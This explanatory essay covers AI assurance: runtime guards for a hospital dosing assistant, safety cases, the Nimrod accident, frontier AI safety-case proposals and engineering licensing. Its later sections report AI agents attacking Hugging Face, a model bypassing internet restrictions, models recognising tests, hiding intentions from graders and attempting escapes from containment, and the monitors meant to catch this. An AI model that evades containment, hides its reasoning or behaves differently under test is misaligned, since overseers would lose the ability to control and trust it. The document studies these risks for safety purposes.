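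The hospital's fixed limit of 15 mg per kilogram, enforced by a few lines of ordinary software, is a guard of this kind. It can be this simple because it doesn't have to calculate the right dose. The guard has to run outside the model, where the model can't change it, and the hospital needs a safe way to continue when the guard blocks a dose, such as asking a pharmacist to calculate one.

Simplicity also makes independence less of a problem, because a guard with no faults can't share one with the model. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that the guard's few lines of code have no faults, and the model proposes a dose above the limit once in 10,000 times. Even if a faulty guard let every such dose through, the chance of one getting past would be at most 1% of 1 in 10,000, or 1 in a million. The engineers don't have to show that the model and the guard fail on different patients, but they must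 assume that a fault in the guard would not make the model worse.

However, the calculation covers only doses that break the rule as written. The limit cannot catch

- a dose that is too small to work
- an overdose below the limit, such as 12 mg per kilogram for a patient whose failing kidneys can cope with only 5
- the wrong drug, or one to which the patient is allergic, at a normal dose
- a second dose given too soon after the first
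- a dangerous combination of two drugs that are each within their limits
- a dose based on the wrong weight or on another patient's record
- a drug that the patient needs and the assistant never proposes.

Other simple checks can deal with some of these. The hospital could set a lower limit as well as an upper one, add up each patient's doses over 24 hours, and compare every drug with an allergy list. Each check needs accurate data, and several may depend on the same record.

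Bloomfield and Rushby also consider it simplistic to multiply the failure rates of successive layers of protection. Suppose 1 proposal in 10,000 is an overdose, the limit blocks 90% of overdoses, and pharmacists caught 99% of overdoses in a trial without the limit. Multiplying these rates gives 1 missed overdose per 10 million proposals. But the limit removes the largest overdoses, which pharmacists also spot most easily. If every overdose they missed in the trial was below the limit, they catch only 90% of those that now reach them, and the real rate is 1 in a million. The rate could be even higher if pharmacists check less carefully because they know the software has a limit.

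Some companies already work this way. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in industries including car-making, banking and defence. They identified containment as one of four ways organisations establish trust in systems that use generative AI. A sample this small can't show how common containment is or how well it works.

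### Tasks without a simple check

A dose limit works because a dose is a number and pharmacologists know roughly where danger begins. Many tasks have no such limit. If the assistant also summarised patients' notes for doctors, a guard against important omissions would have to read the notes and identify what matters, which is nearly the whole task. Similarly, the rule "stop before you hit anything" is simple, but a self-driving car needs a learned model to recognise what is in front of it.

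Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is often difficult to build a guard that can perceive its surroundings without AI. In such cases they look for ways to reduce the trust placed in the guard, such as using several different components. This again raises the question of whether the components fail independently, and the measurements of language models give little reason to assume that they do.

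The difficulty grows as AI takes over more of a system, because less of the system is conventional software that can guard against the AI's failures. People then tend to concentrate on making the AI itself safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers should do the opposite and concentrate on using AI safely within a larger system. Their advice is sound where a designer can still choose what the AI controls, but it is much less help to someone who wants an AI to do a whole job that nobody can easily check.

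A partial check may still be worthwhile. Ordinary software can check that a summary mentions every drug and allergy on the patient's structured record, though it can't determine whether a remark in a nurse's note matters. The hospital can also limit what depends on the summary by letting doctors use it to decide which patient to see first but not what to prescribe. Doctors would still have to read the notes before prescribing, so the assistant would save them less time.

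## Safety cases

The hospital has several grounds for relying on its assistant: a long run of comparisons with pharmacists' own figures, a dose limit, an allergy check, and a pharmacist who confirms every dose. Each addresses only some dangers, so someone has to decide whether together they are enough, and explain that decision to people who had no part in it. Many industries require this explanation to be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

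A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the software blocks every dose above 15 mg per kilogram of recorded weight". Evidence is a record of something people did or observed, such as 500 attempts to get a larger dose past the software, all of which were blocked. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, in this case why 500 blocked doses are a good reason to believe that the software blocks every dose above the limit.

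A safety case differs from other safety documents because it contains an argument. With a checklist, staff confirm that they did each task, but nobody has to explain why those tasks are enough. A test report contains results, but readers must work out what follows from them. A certificate shows that an authority was satisfied, but usually not why. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) quote in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" about a given use in a given setting. The hospital's case for adults would therefore not cover a new children's ward.

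### From rules to arguments

Prescriptive rules, like the boiler code, tell manufacturers how to build a device. They work well for familiar devices but less well for a new type of nuclear reactor, because regulators have little experience to base detailed rules on. A company can also follow every rule and still build a device that is dangerous in a way no rule covers.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the nuclear industry was the first in Britain to formally introduce safety cases, in 1965. Under this approach, known as goal-setting regulation, the authority decides how safe a plant must be and the operator has to show how its plant meets that standard. Operators can then use new designs, but they have to find the dangers themselves. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, regulations made in 1992 required safety cases for offshore oil and gas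 installations. Carmakers, healthcare organisations and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them.

Goal-setting also makes the regulator's job harder. An inspector can measure a boiler plate in minutes, but judging a long argument takes time and expertise, and a bad argument may still persuade the regulator.

### A safety case for the dosing assistant

The hospital's top claim might be that its assistant, with the current version of the model, is acceptably safe for proposing doses of 40 listed drugs to adults on six wards. "Acceptably safe" here means fewer than one seriously harmful dose given to a patient in ten years. The hospital could support the claim with four subclaims (all figures are illustrative):

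| Subclaim | Evidence | Strongest doubt | If the model is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant proposes doses only for adults on the listed wards, and only of the listed drugs | Tests of the software that checks each request against the lists | A record may show the wrong age or ward | Stands |
| The model proposes a dangerous dose at most once in 100,000 | 300,000 proposals without one, each compared with a pharmacist's own figure | Next year's patients may differ from those in the comparison | Lapses |
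| The dose limit, allergy check and pharmacists stop at least 98% of dangerous proposals | 150 planted errors, none of which got through | The model's real mistakes may be harder to spot than the planted ones | Lapses in part |
| Staff will notice changes that make the evidence out of date, and will stop using the assistant until they have retested it | A log of every change, and a drill in which a test copy of the records software switched to pounds | A supplier may change something without telling the hospital | Stands |

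The argument has to show that these together establish the top claim. In ten years the assistant will make 3.65 million proposals. If at most 1 in 100,000 is dangerous, the expected number of dangerous proposals is at most 36.5. If the checks stop 98% of those, the expected number that reach a patient is at most 36.5 × 0.02, or 0.73, which is just within the target. But if the model's real mistakes are harder to spot than the planted ones, and the checks miss 10% of them, that limit rises to 3.65.

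When the supplier replaces the model, the top claim lapses because it names the version. The tests of the age, ward and drug lists remain valid, since that software runs outside the model. The record of 300,000 proposals came from the old model, so that count starts again. The dose limit still works whatever the new model proposes. However, the hospital planted errors that resembled the old model's mistakes, and pharmacists may be worse at spotting the new model's.

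After 60 days without a dangerous proposal, instead of 300, the hospital could claim only a rate of 1 in 20,000, which allows about 183 dangerous proposals in ten years. To stay within its target, it would have to show that the checks stop 99.5% of them. That would take a test in which the checks catch all 600 planted errors, and checks that stop only 99% would almost certainly fail it. Writing out the safety case at least lets the managers see, before they accept the new model, that a shorter trial means the checks must pass a harder test.

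### Putting doubts on record

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) argues that such arguments should be built more strictly. In current practice, many steps are inductive: the subclaims strongly support the claim above them but do not guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want the steps to be deductive, so that the claim must be true if all its subclaims are true.

The hospital's argument fails this test. All four subclaims could be true and a patient could still be seriously harmed because the assistant never proposed a drug the patient needed. To make the step deductive, the hospital would have to add what Bloomfield and Rushby call a side claim, for example that the assistant can harm patients only by proposing a dangerous dose. Once written down, that claim is obviously false, so the hospital has to add a check for missing drugs or weaken its top-level claim.

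Bloomfield and Rushby demand deductive steps mainly because a looser step can hide doubts, since nobody has written down what it assumes. For example, safety engineers often argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with each hazard on a list. The deductive version also needs a claim that the list is complete, supported by evidence from a hazard analysis. If no one can close such a gap, Bloomfield and Rushby want the engineers to acknowledge it and give it special attention. Early in a project, they would let engineers fill the gap with a side claim that amounts to "something missing here", as a reminder.

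A deductive argument is still no more certain than its premises. Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, and Bloomfield and Rushby ask only that premises be plausible. But the deductive form lets the hospital know which premise to worry about.

They apply the same strictness to evidence, which should help people tell a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe is

weight = (A − B) ÷ (A + B)

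where A is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and B is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that the model's rate of dangerous proposals is either 1 in a million, as the hospital hopes, or 1 in 100,000. A clean run of 3,000 proposals has a probability of 0.997 at the lower rate and 0.970 at the higher one, so its weight is only about 0.01. For a clean run of 300,000, the probabilities are 0.74 and 0.05, and the weight is 0.87.

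Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on such judgements, but they think asking the question is useful. They give the example of engineers who carefully validated their way of judging test results on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, this seemingly strong evidence has zero weight for the changed requirements. The old model's 300,000 proposals have the same weakness, because they would look just as good if the new model were dangerous.

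A defeater is a doubt that could overturn part of a case. Some defeaters show that the evidence is too weak, as when a critic points out that the hospital planted only obvious errors. Others are evidence that a claim is false, such as a fatal dose that got past a pharmacist. The people who wrote the case must either show that the doubt is mistaken or change the system or the argument, and they must record what they did. They can also write a countercase, an argument that the system is *not* safe.

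People who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias and tend to read the evidence in its favour. Outside reviewers help, but they usually get involved late and only occasionally. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a conclusion justified when no credible doubt remains that would change it. Other doubts will always remain, but someone must have examined each one and decided to accept it.

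### When the case becomes paperwork

A 2006 accident showed how badly confirmation bias can damage a safety case. On 2 September, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), concluded that leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. The contractor BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and competent work on it should have revealed the danger.

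Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years. They treated the safety case as a way to document its safety, and left about 40% of the hazards open. The aircraft did have a good record, but engineers had added equipment since it entered service, including its in-flight refuelling system.

Safety engineers already knew about this problem. Tim Kelly had criticised "safety case shelf-ware" in 2008, and Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that only rubber-stamp a decision. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but make the documents shorter and clearer, have the people responsible for the aircraft write them, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases. Feakins and colleagues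 propose tying the safety case to the daily work of finding and reducing risks, so that the document records what engineers did instead of justifying a decision afterwards.

Nobody following Bloomfield and Rushby's rules could have concluded that the Nimrod was safe while so many hazards remained open. But the open hazards were already on record, and recording hazards protects people only if someone who reads the record has the authority to ground the aircraft and does so.

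### Borrowing the method for general-purpose AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposes safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI. It argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal covers the companies that develop these systems but not those that build products on them, so the hospital would still have to write its own case.

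Clymer and colleagues published another early proposal that year. It focused on decisions to deploy a model and on catastrophes, which they defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. The UK's AI Security Institute then sketched particular arguments. In an inability argument, the developer claims that a model could not carry out, say, a serious cyberattack even if someone asked it to. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards would prevent a disaster even if the model tried to cause one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind referred to this research in their safety policies.

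Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, work in the older field of safety engineering. They support the aim but think that AI researchers have adopted the name without much of the method. The early proposals recommend safety cases partly because other industries have used them, but this is no longer a good reason if AI developers don't adopt those industries' actual practices.

Their main objection is that the AI proposals mostly deal with a finished model, so a developer argues that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. In established practice, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. Aircraft engines, for example, are safe to use because of decisions that engineers made throughout the design, and firing birds at them is one check among many. Feakins and colleagues also object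 to splitting the work into pieces such as a "pretraining safety case", since choices made at one stage affect the risks at another.

Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments. In one published example, evidence is placed directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. They also question a definition of harm that begins at thousands of deaths. A model that pursues the wrong goal is a recognised hazard, and it would be odd to count it only once the damage reached billions of dollars. They think the proposals leave unclear who decides which hazards count.

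In their version, a developer lists the hazards, removes those it can, and makes the others less likely or less harmful. It records each hazard in a log, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Their example is a model that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The training data are too large for the developer to remove everything relevant, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on human preferences can make a model more inclined to flatter its users, and the developer has to decide whether to accept that side effect.

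British regulators usually require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an operator may stop reducing a risk when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this principle could help with risks to human survival, where even a tiny probability seems to outweigh everything else. It is hard to see how it could, because if the possible harm is effectively infinite, no cost of reducing it would be disproportionate, and the developer would never be allowed to stop.

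Their objection to relying on final tests is strong, particularly as some models behave differently when they recognise a test. But the comparison with aircraft engines shows how far AI is from the practice they recommend. An engine designer can calculate how a thicker blade will change the stresses in it, whereas a model developer, even with a record of every training decision, usually has to test the finished model to find out what those decisions did.

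### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Safety cases became an urgent question for OpenAI in 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and another of its models bypassed internet restrictions in September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, states that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for actions that score well. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

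The documents must cover three safeguards. One is alignment training, meant to make the model act as its developers intend. The evidence includes reviews of the training data by people and AI agents, corrections to tasks that a model could cheat on, and stress tests of the model's behaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block a run. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model that earned rewards for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to hide its intentions.

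Another safeguard is containment. The evidence for it comes from repeated attempts to break out of the isolated environment, some made by partly trained versions of the models. The developer should record the agents' activity in logs that nobody can alter. The remaining safeguard is live monitoring that catches known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

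OpenAI also describes who should review the documents, as Bu Shuqing reports for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Another member of the team looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissenting report that the team responsible for the run has to answer. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

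Several of these rules address the older criticisms. The dissenting report resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase, and the vetoes give someone the authority to act on a doubt. OpenAI also asks for the argument during training, earlier than in the proposals that Feakins and colleagues criticised. But the guidelines leave out internal use and public release, so they still cover only one stage of a model's life cycle.

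Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI as thezvi, welcomed the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* as far better than current practice. But he doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worried about the habit of listing risks one by one. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to supplement such a list with a claim that it is complete. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't limited to one level of management. He wants an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

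The guidelines soon faced a practical test. Singh's Reuters report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, states that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, with internet access barred. Three weeks later, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Each vulnerability is a possible defeater for any safety case that relied on the isolation of those systems, and somebody has to work out whether the argument still holds.

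Whether people do that work honestly depends on more than the rules. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, says in a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. The Nimrod's safety case is a good reason to take him seriously, since the Ministry of Defence already had rules for writing safety cases.

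### Arguments about a poorly understood model

By November 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more heavily on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Much of the safety argument then concerns the model's surroundings rather than the model itself. Engineers can confirm that a computer network has no internet connection without knowing how the model works, much as the hospital can test its dose limit.

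A claim about containment still depends partly on what the model can do. OpenAI tests its isolated environments by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. If those models fail, that is evidence that the environments can contain them, but a more capable successor might find a way out that they missed.

Claims about the model itself are much harder to support. In November OpenAI hired Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, to assess four of them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims:

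- training did not encourage the model to subvert its safeguards
- demanding tests do not provoke it to do so
- models have not tried to do so during use inside the company
- the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable.

The claims about tests and internal use depend heavily on the claim about detection. If a model could subvert its safeguards without leaving any visible sign, a dangerous model would be almost as likely as a safe one to have a clean record, so the record would be almost no evidence of safety. Assessors can train a model to misbehave in known ways and measure how often the monitors catch it, but misbehavior that arises without such training may be harder to spot.

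Someone who can't explain how a model works can therefore still make a sound case for a narrow claim, such as the hospital's, if the task is stable and people can test the safeguards. A case that a powerful new model will never work against its developers would currently need the side claim "something missing here" on at least one step. The reviewers would then have to decide whether to let the training run continue despite that gap or veto it.

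## Professional duty and licensing

OpenAI's guidelines let senior leaders veto a training run, but OpenAI could withdraw that power. A structural engineer who refuses to approve a bridge has more support from outside the company. The law may forbid building from unapproved plans, any other engineer the company asks has the same duty to refuse, and a state board can punish an engineer who gives in. The case for licensing AI developers is that they need the same kind of support.

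"Professional responsibility" can mean any of four things:

| | What it is | Who enforces it | What a person can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | Rules of conduct that a profession adopts for its members | The professional society | Membership and reputation |
| Licence to practise | The state's permission to do certain work | A licensing board | The right to do that work |
| Signed responsibility | A named person's statement that they made or supervised a design and stand behind it | The board, and officials who turn away unsigned plans | The licence, if they signed carelessly |
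| Legal liability | A duty to pay for harm, or in serious cases punishment for causing it | The courts | Money, or in criminal cases liberty |

The hospital's pharmacists have all four: they have a professional code, they hold a licence, they put their name on each dose they confirm, and an injured patient can sue them, though the hospital or its insurer usually pays. The people who trained the assistant's model may have almost none of this, since they don't need a licence and don't sign their work. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, has a code of ethics, but developers don't have to join. A patient harmed by a faulty model would normally sue the company rather than the developers.

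### What a licensed engineer may and must do

In the United States, each state licenses engineers. Candidates usually need to earn an approved degree, work under supervision for about four years, and pass two exams. They can then call themselves professional engineers, offer engineering services to the public, and put their seal on plans. The seal means the engineer prepared the plans or closely supervised the people who did.

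Engineers must not seal work outside their competence, work they didn't supervise, or a design they believe is unsafe. If an employer or client overrules them and lives are in danger, the profession's code requires them to tell the employer and, where appropriate, the authorities. Refusing to sign matters because a city's building department won't accept structural plans without a seal, though the client can still take the plans to another engineer, who might be less careful.

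The same rules apply to engineers who use AI. If a model suggests a beam's thickness, whoever seals the drawing is responsible for that thickness. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, call accountability non-negotiable in their field and want AI to be a tool rather than a substitute for engineering judgement.

However, most American engineers have no licence and don't need one. Many states have an industrial exemption, which lets a company's employees design its products without a licensed engineer's approval. Engineers who work this way design most cars, aircraft and household appliances. The company is responsible for the product, and a government agency also has to approve the design of some products, such as airliners.

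A 2018 accident in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts exposed a weakness in the exemption. A gas company was replacing an old iron main, and its plans, which no licensed engineer had to approve, left the pressure sensors connected to the old pipe. When workers shut that pipe off, its pressure fell, so the pressure regulators let more and more gas into the rest of the network. The resulting fires and explosions in homes killed one person and injured more than twenty. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended ending the exemption for this kind of work, and Massachusetts did so.

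### Three disasters

The professional rules that followed engineering disasters did not always address their causes. The histories are more complicated than engineers often suggest when they cite those disasters to explain the rules.

On 29 August 1907 the half-built Quebec Bridge fell into the St Lawrence River and killed 75 workers. Theodore Cooper, its consulting engineer, was one of the best-known bridge designers in North America. He had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, but the company designing the steelwork did not properly recalculate the bridge's weight. Work was well advanced when the mistake was found, and Cooper accepted the higher stresses. He had also resisted a government plan to have another engineer review his decisions.

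Cooper was in poor health and supervised the work from New York. That August his young inspector on the site, Norman McLure, found that some of the steel was bending, and travelled to New York to tell him. Cooper telegraphed the steel company's office in Pennsylvania to add no more load. The bridge fell that afternoon, before the order reached the site. An official inquiry blamed errors of judgement by Cooper and the company's chief designer.

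An exam would hardly have kept Cooper out of the profession. The project had no independent check on him, and nobody on site had both the knowledge and the authority to stop work. Canadian provinces passed most of their licensing laws from 1920 onwards, and in 1925 engineers began to take a solemn obligation and wear an iron ring. Many engineers connect the laws and the ritual with the bridge, although they came more than a decade later, and the popular story that the first rings were made from the wreckage is probably a legend. The obligation belongs with codes of ethics rather than with licensing, since nobody loses the right to practise for breaking it.

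The explosion at the school in New London, Texas, led to a law much more quickly. To save money, the school had switched to waste gas from the local oilfield. The gas had no smell, so nobody noticed when it leaked and collected under the building. On 18 March 1937 a spark, probably from an electric sander, set it off and killed about 300 people, most of them children. Within months Texas had passed a law requiring engineers to register with the state and a measure requiring gas companies to add a smell to their gas.

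The smell added to gas dealt directly with the cause, and it protects people whether or not an engineer designed their heating. It is much harder to show that the licensing law would have led someone competent to look at the gas connection, though it might have. Not every licensing law followed a disaster. Wyoming passed the first licensing law in the United States in 1907, largely because unqualified people were submitting poor maps with their claims to water.

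In the third case the engineers already had licences. Two walkways hung one above the other in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. In the original design, long rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one, so each walkway put its own weight on the rods. The steel fabricator proposed using two sets of shorter rods, with the lower walkway hanging from the upper one. If each walkway put a load P on each of its connections, the change had this effect:

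load on an upper connection = P in the original design, 2P as built

On 17 July 1981 the walkways fell on a crowded dance and killed 114 people. Investigators found that the connections as built could carry only about 30% of the load that the city's building code required. Even the original design would have reached only about 60%. The engineers' firm had stamped the fabricator's drawings as reviewed, but nobody there had calculated the strength of the new connection.

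The engineers argued that fabricators customarily designed such connections. Missouri's licensing authorities rejected this, because the engineer who seals a structural design remains responsible for it even if somebody else works out the details. They found Jack Gillum, who had sealed the drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, guilty of gross negligence, and revoked their licences in 1986. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges. Companies and their insurers paid the victims and their families more than $100 million. Licensing had not prevented the mistake, but because one man had sealed the drawings, those involved could not easily blame somebody else.

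### Whether licences make people safer

There is little good evidence that licensing engineers reduces accidents. Every American state had a licensing law by about 1950, so researchers today have no unlicensed state to compare with the others. Like the boiler code, the laws arrived alongside building codes, better materials and more inspection, which makes their effect hard to isolate. Collapses are also rare, so detecting even a large effect would take many years.

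Studies of other occupations give mixed results. In 2015 the White House reviewed the research on occupational licensing and reported that most of it found no improvement in quality or safety. One exception is a study of midwives in the early twentieth century, in which Mark Anderson and three other economists compared states and cities that introduced licensing at different times. They found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by several per cent. An older study, by Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston, linked stricter licensing of electricians to more deaths by electrocution, possibly because people who couldn't afford an electrician did the work themselves.

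The midwives' result is encouraging for supporters of licensing, but it comes from a time when many midwives had no training. An exam excludes people who lack basic knowledge, and few people at leading AI companies lack it. Most of the engineers who design airliners have no licence. Regulators examine the aircraft instead, and airliners are extremely safe.

If licensing helps in AI, it will more likely be because someone has to sign off and can refuse than because an exam keeps incompetent people out.

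### The software precedent

In 1998, Texas became the first American state to license software engineers. It had no software exam at first, so it licensed experienced people based on their records.

The ACM opposed licensing in 1999. It thought that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable, and it worried that a licence would give the public false confidence. In its view, there was no body of knowledge that an exam could test to assure the public of the quality of a licensed programmer's work. Candidates for an engineering licence also had to pass a general exam on subjects such as thermodynamics, which few programmers had studied and most would never use. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had run the experiment with 27 missile programs, later served on an ACM task force on safety-critical software that also advised against licensing.

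The ACM opposed licensing software engineers, but around the same time it adopted a code of ethics for them, which it had written with the IEEE Computer Society, another large professional body. David Parnas, a computer scientist who was also a licensed engineer in Canada, disagreed with the ACM about licensing. He argued that the fundamentals of good software design change slowly, even if programming languages change quickly, and that the public needs a minimum standard.

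Supporters of licensing eventually secured a P.E. exam in software engineering, which candidates first sat in 2013. C+S Engineer Media's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that ten state licensing boards wrote letters in its favour. According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), the National Society of Professional Engineers, two IEEE bodies and the Texas board helped develop it.

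Only 81 candidates took the software engineering licensing exam over five sittings, or about 16 each time, according to NCEES, the national council that sets engineering exams. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and it ended this one after April 2019.

Too few people took the exam for anyone to measure its effect on software, so the low turnout doesn't show whether the ACM was right about safety. Programmers probably showed little interest because they had no use for a licence. Most worked for companies that the industrial exemption covered, and no official rejected a program because it lacked a seal. A voluntary licence for AI developers would probably fail in the same way. To attract candidates, the law would have to reserve some work for licence holders, as it does for pharmacists.

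### An argument for licensing AI developers

A licensing exam needs an agreed body of knowledge. In *Data Science*, a talk from some years ago, Lawrence says that professions exist largely to write down best practice and to build trust between practitioners and the public. He guessed that data science had reached about the stage of software engineering in the 1980s. People understood the equivalent of programming but knew much less about designing whole systems and looking after their data. Methods have improved a great deal since then, but developers still change them faster than most licensing boards could rewrite an exam.

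Supporters can reply, as Parnas did, that an exam should cover lasting knowledge. Examiners could ask candidates how many failure-free trials it takes to support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, why two checkers that read the same record may fail together, or what an ablation study is for. Much of this knowledge is decades old, and many capable machine-learning researchers have never had to learn it. Such an exam would be reasonable for people who build systems like the hospital's. But a candidate could answer every question correctly and still be unable to predict how a new general-purpose model will behave, which is the ability people would most like a licence to certify.

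Licensing also requires an identifiable person who can answer for the work. Hundreds of people contribute to a hotel, yet Missouri held the engineer who sealed one hotel's structural drawings responsible for a connection that someone else had detailed. This case weakens the objection that no one can fairly take responsibility for a large model because hundreds of people may contribute to it.

A bigger problem is that the signer could not check a model by calculation, as a structural engineer can check a connection. Dividing the job among several signers may not help much. Lawrence gives the example of a self-driving car in which one learned component detects the road and another detects cyclists. Improving the road detector may worsen the cyclist detector, which had come to depend on the old road detector's quirks. The car could therefore be dangerous even if two people had each signed honestly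 for their own component.

A signature is most useful on a claim the signer can test. Someone at the hospital could reasonably sign its safety case, because the claim is narrow. If the law required a signature on the claim that a frontier model is safe for any use, careful people would refuse, and the company would have to find someone less careful. A signature can also put the blame on the wrong person. The hospital's pharmacists are licensed and sign for every dose, but if managers allow them two seconds for each, their signatures expose them to blame without helping patients.

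The third premise is that a licensed person could refuse. Critics point out that an AI company could dismiss anyone who did, or move the work to another country. Both would be harder if the law required a licensed person's signature before the product could be sold, because a replacement would be bound by the same code and a foreign product would need a signature too. This requirement would not stop a company from training a model abroad and using it only inside the company. Some of the dangers arise from such internal use, as the attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing did.

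Refusing to approve a system can also do harm. People who can lose their careers for approving a bad system, but not for blocking a good one, may block too much. If an assistant would prevent more overdoses than it caused, keeping it out of the hospital would harm patients. Engineers are partly protected from this pressure because they are judged against what a careful colleague would have done, so an engineer who followed accepted practice has a good defence even if the structure fails. AI has few such accepted practices, so a developer would find it harder to know when it was safe to sign. The argument's premise about a body of knowledge therefore needs the most work.

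### What exists in 2026

Recent American measures put most of their duties on companies and on the people who audit them.

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first law in the country that requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and let an auditor check that it does. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but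 the company may require that they stay on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

The lead auditor has to sign the report and certify the results, which makes the auditor responsible for the audit but not for the model. An engineer's seal, by contrast, covers the design itself. Because the company writes its own framework and chooses its own danger thresholds, an auditor could truthfully certify a company that fully complied with a weak framework.

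The Illinois act also makes a company liable for a fine of up to $1 million if it skips the audit, breaks its own framework or fails to report a serious incident, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company that the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case under the act. It gives injured people no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights in place.

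Two other parts of the act loosely resemble licensing. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nobody has to show that they are competent. Employees who assess or manage serious risks also can't be punished for reporting a substantial danger to the authorities, and the company must give them an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on its response. These protections would have been useful to McLure in 1907. But the act doesn't require these employees to report dangers, as an engineer's code does, and it doesn't give them the authority to stop anything.

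California's new law (CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) comes closer to a licence, but it applies to auditors. From 2029, only auditors on a public register may sell or carry out audits of the controls that state law requires for AI systems. The state can remove auditors who break the rules, after giving them a chance to correct the problem. Auditors may not assess their own work, or send someone to audit a company if that person had a major part in the same work there during the previous 12 months. They must also sign and date a statement that they followed the law.

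Auditors can register without passing an exam. Applicants describe their services and procedures and list any certificates they hold, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which implies that some are missing. Licensed accountants can meet many of the rules by following their own profession's standards. They are the only group in the law with a full professional licence, but it is for accounting, not AI. Legislators also softened a rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier version barred this for 12 months after the audit, while the final one bars it only during the audit.

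California's legislature also passed a companion bill, SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, CIO Dive reports.

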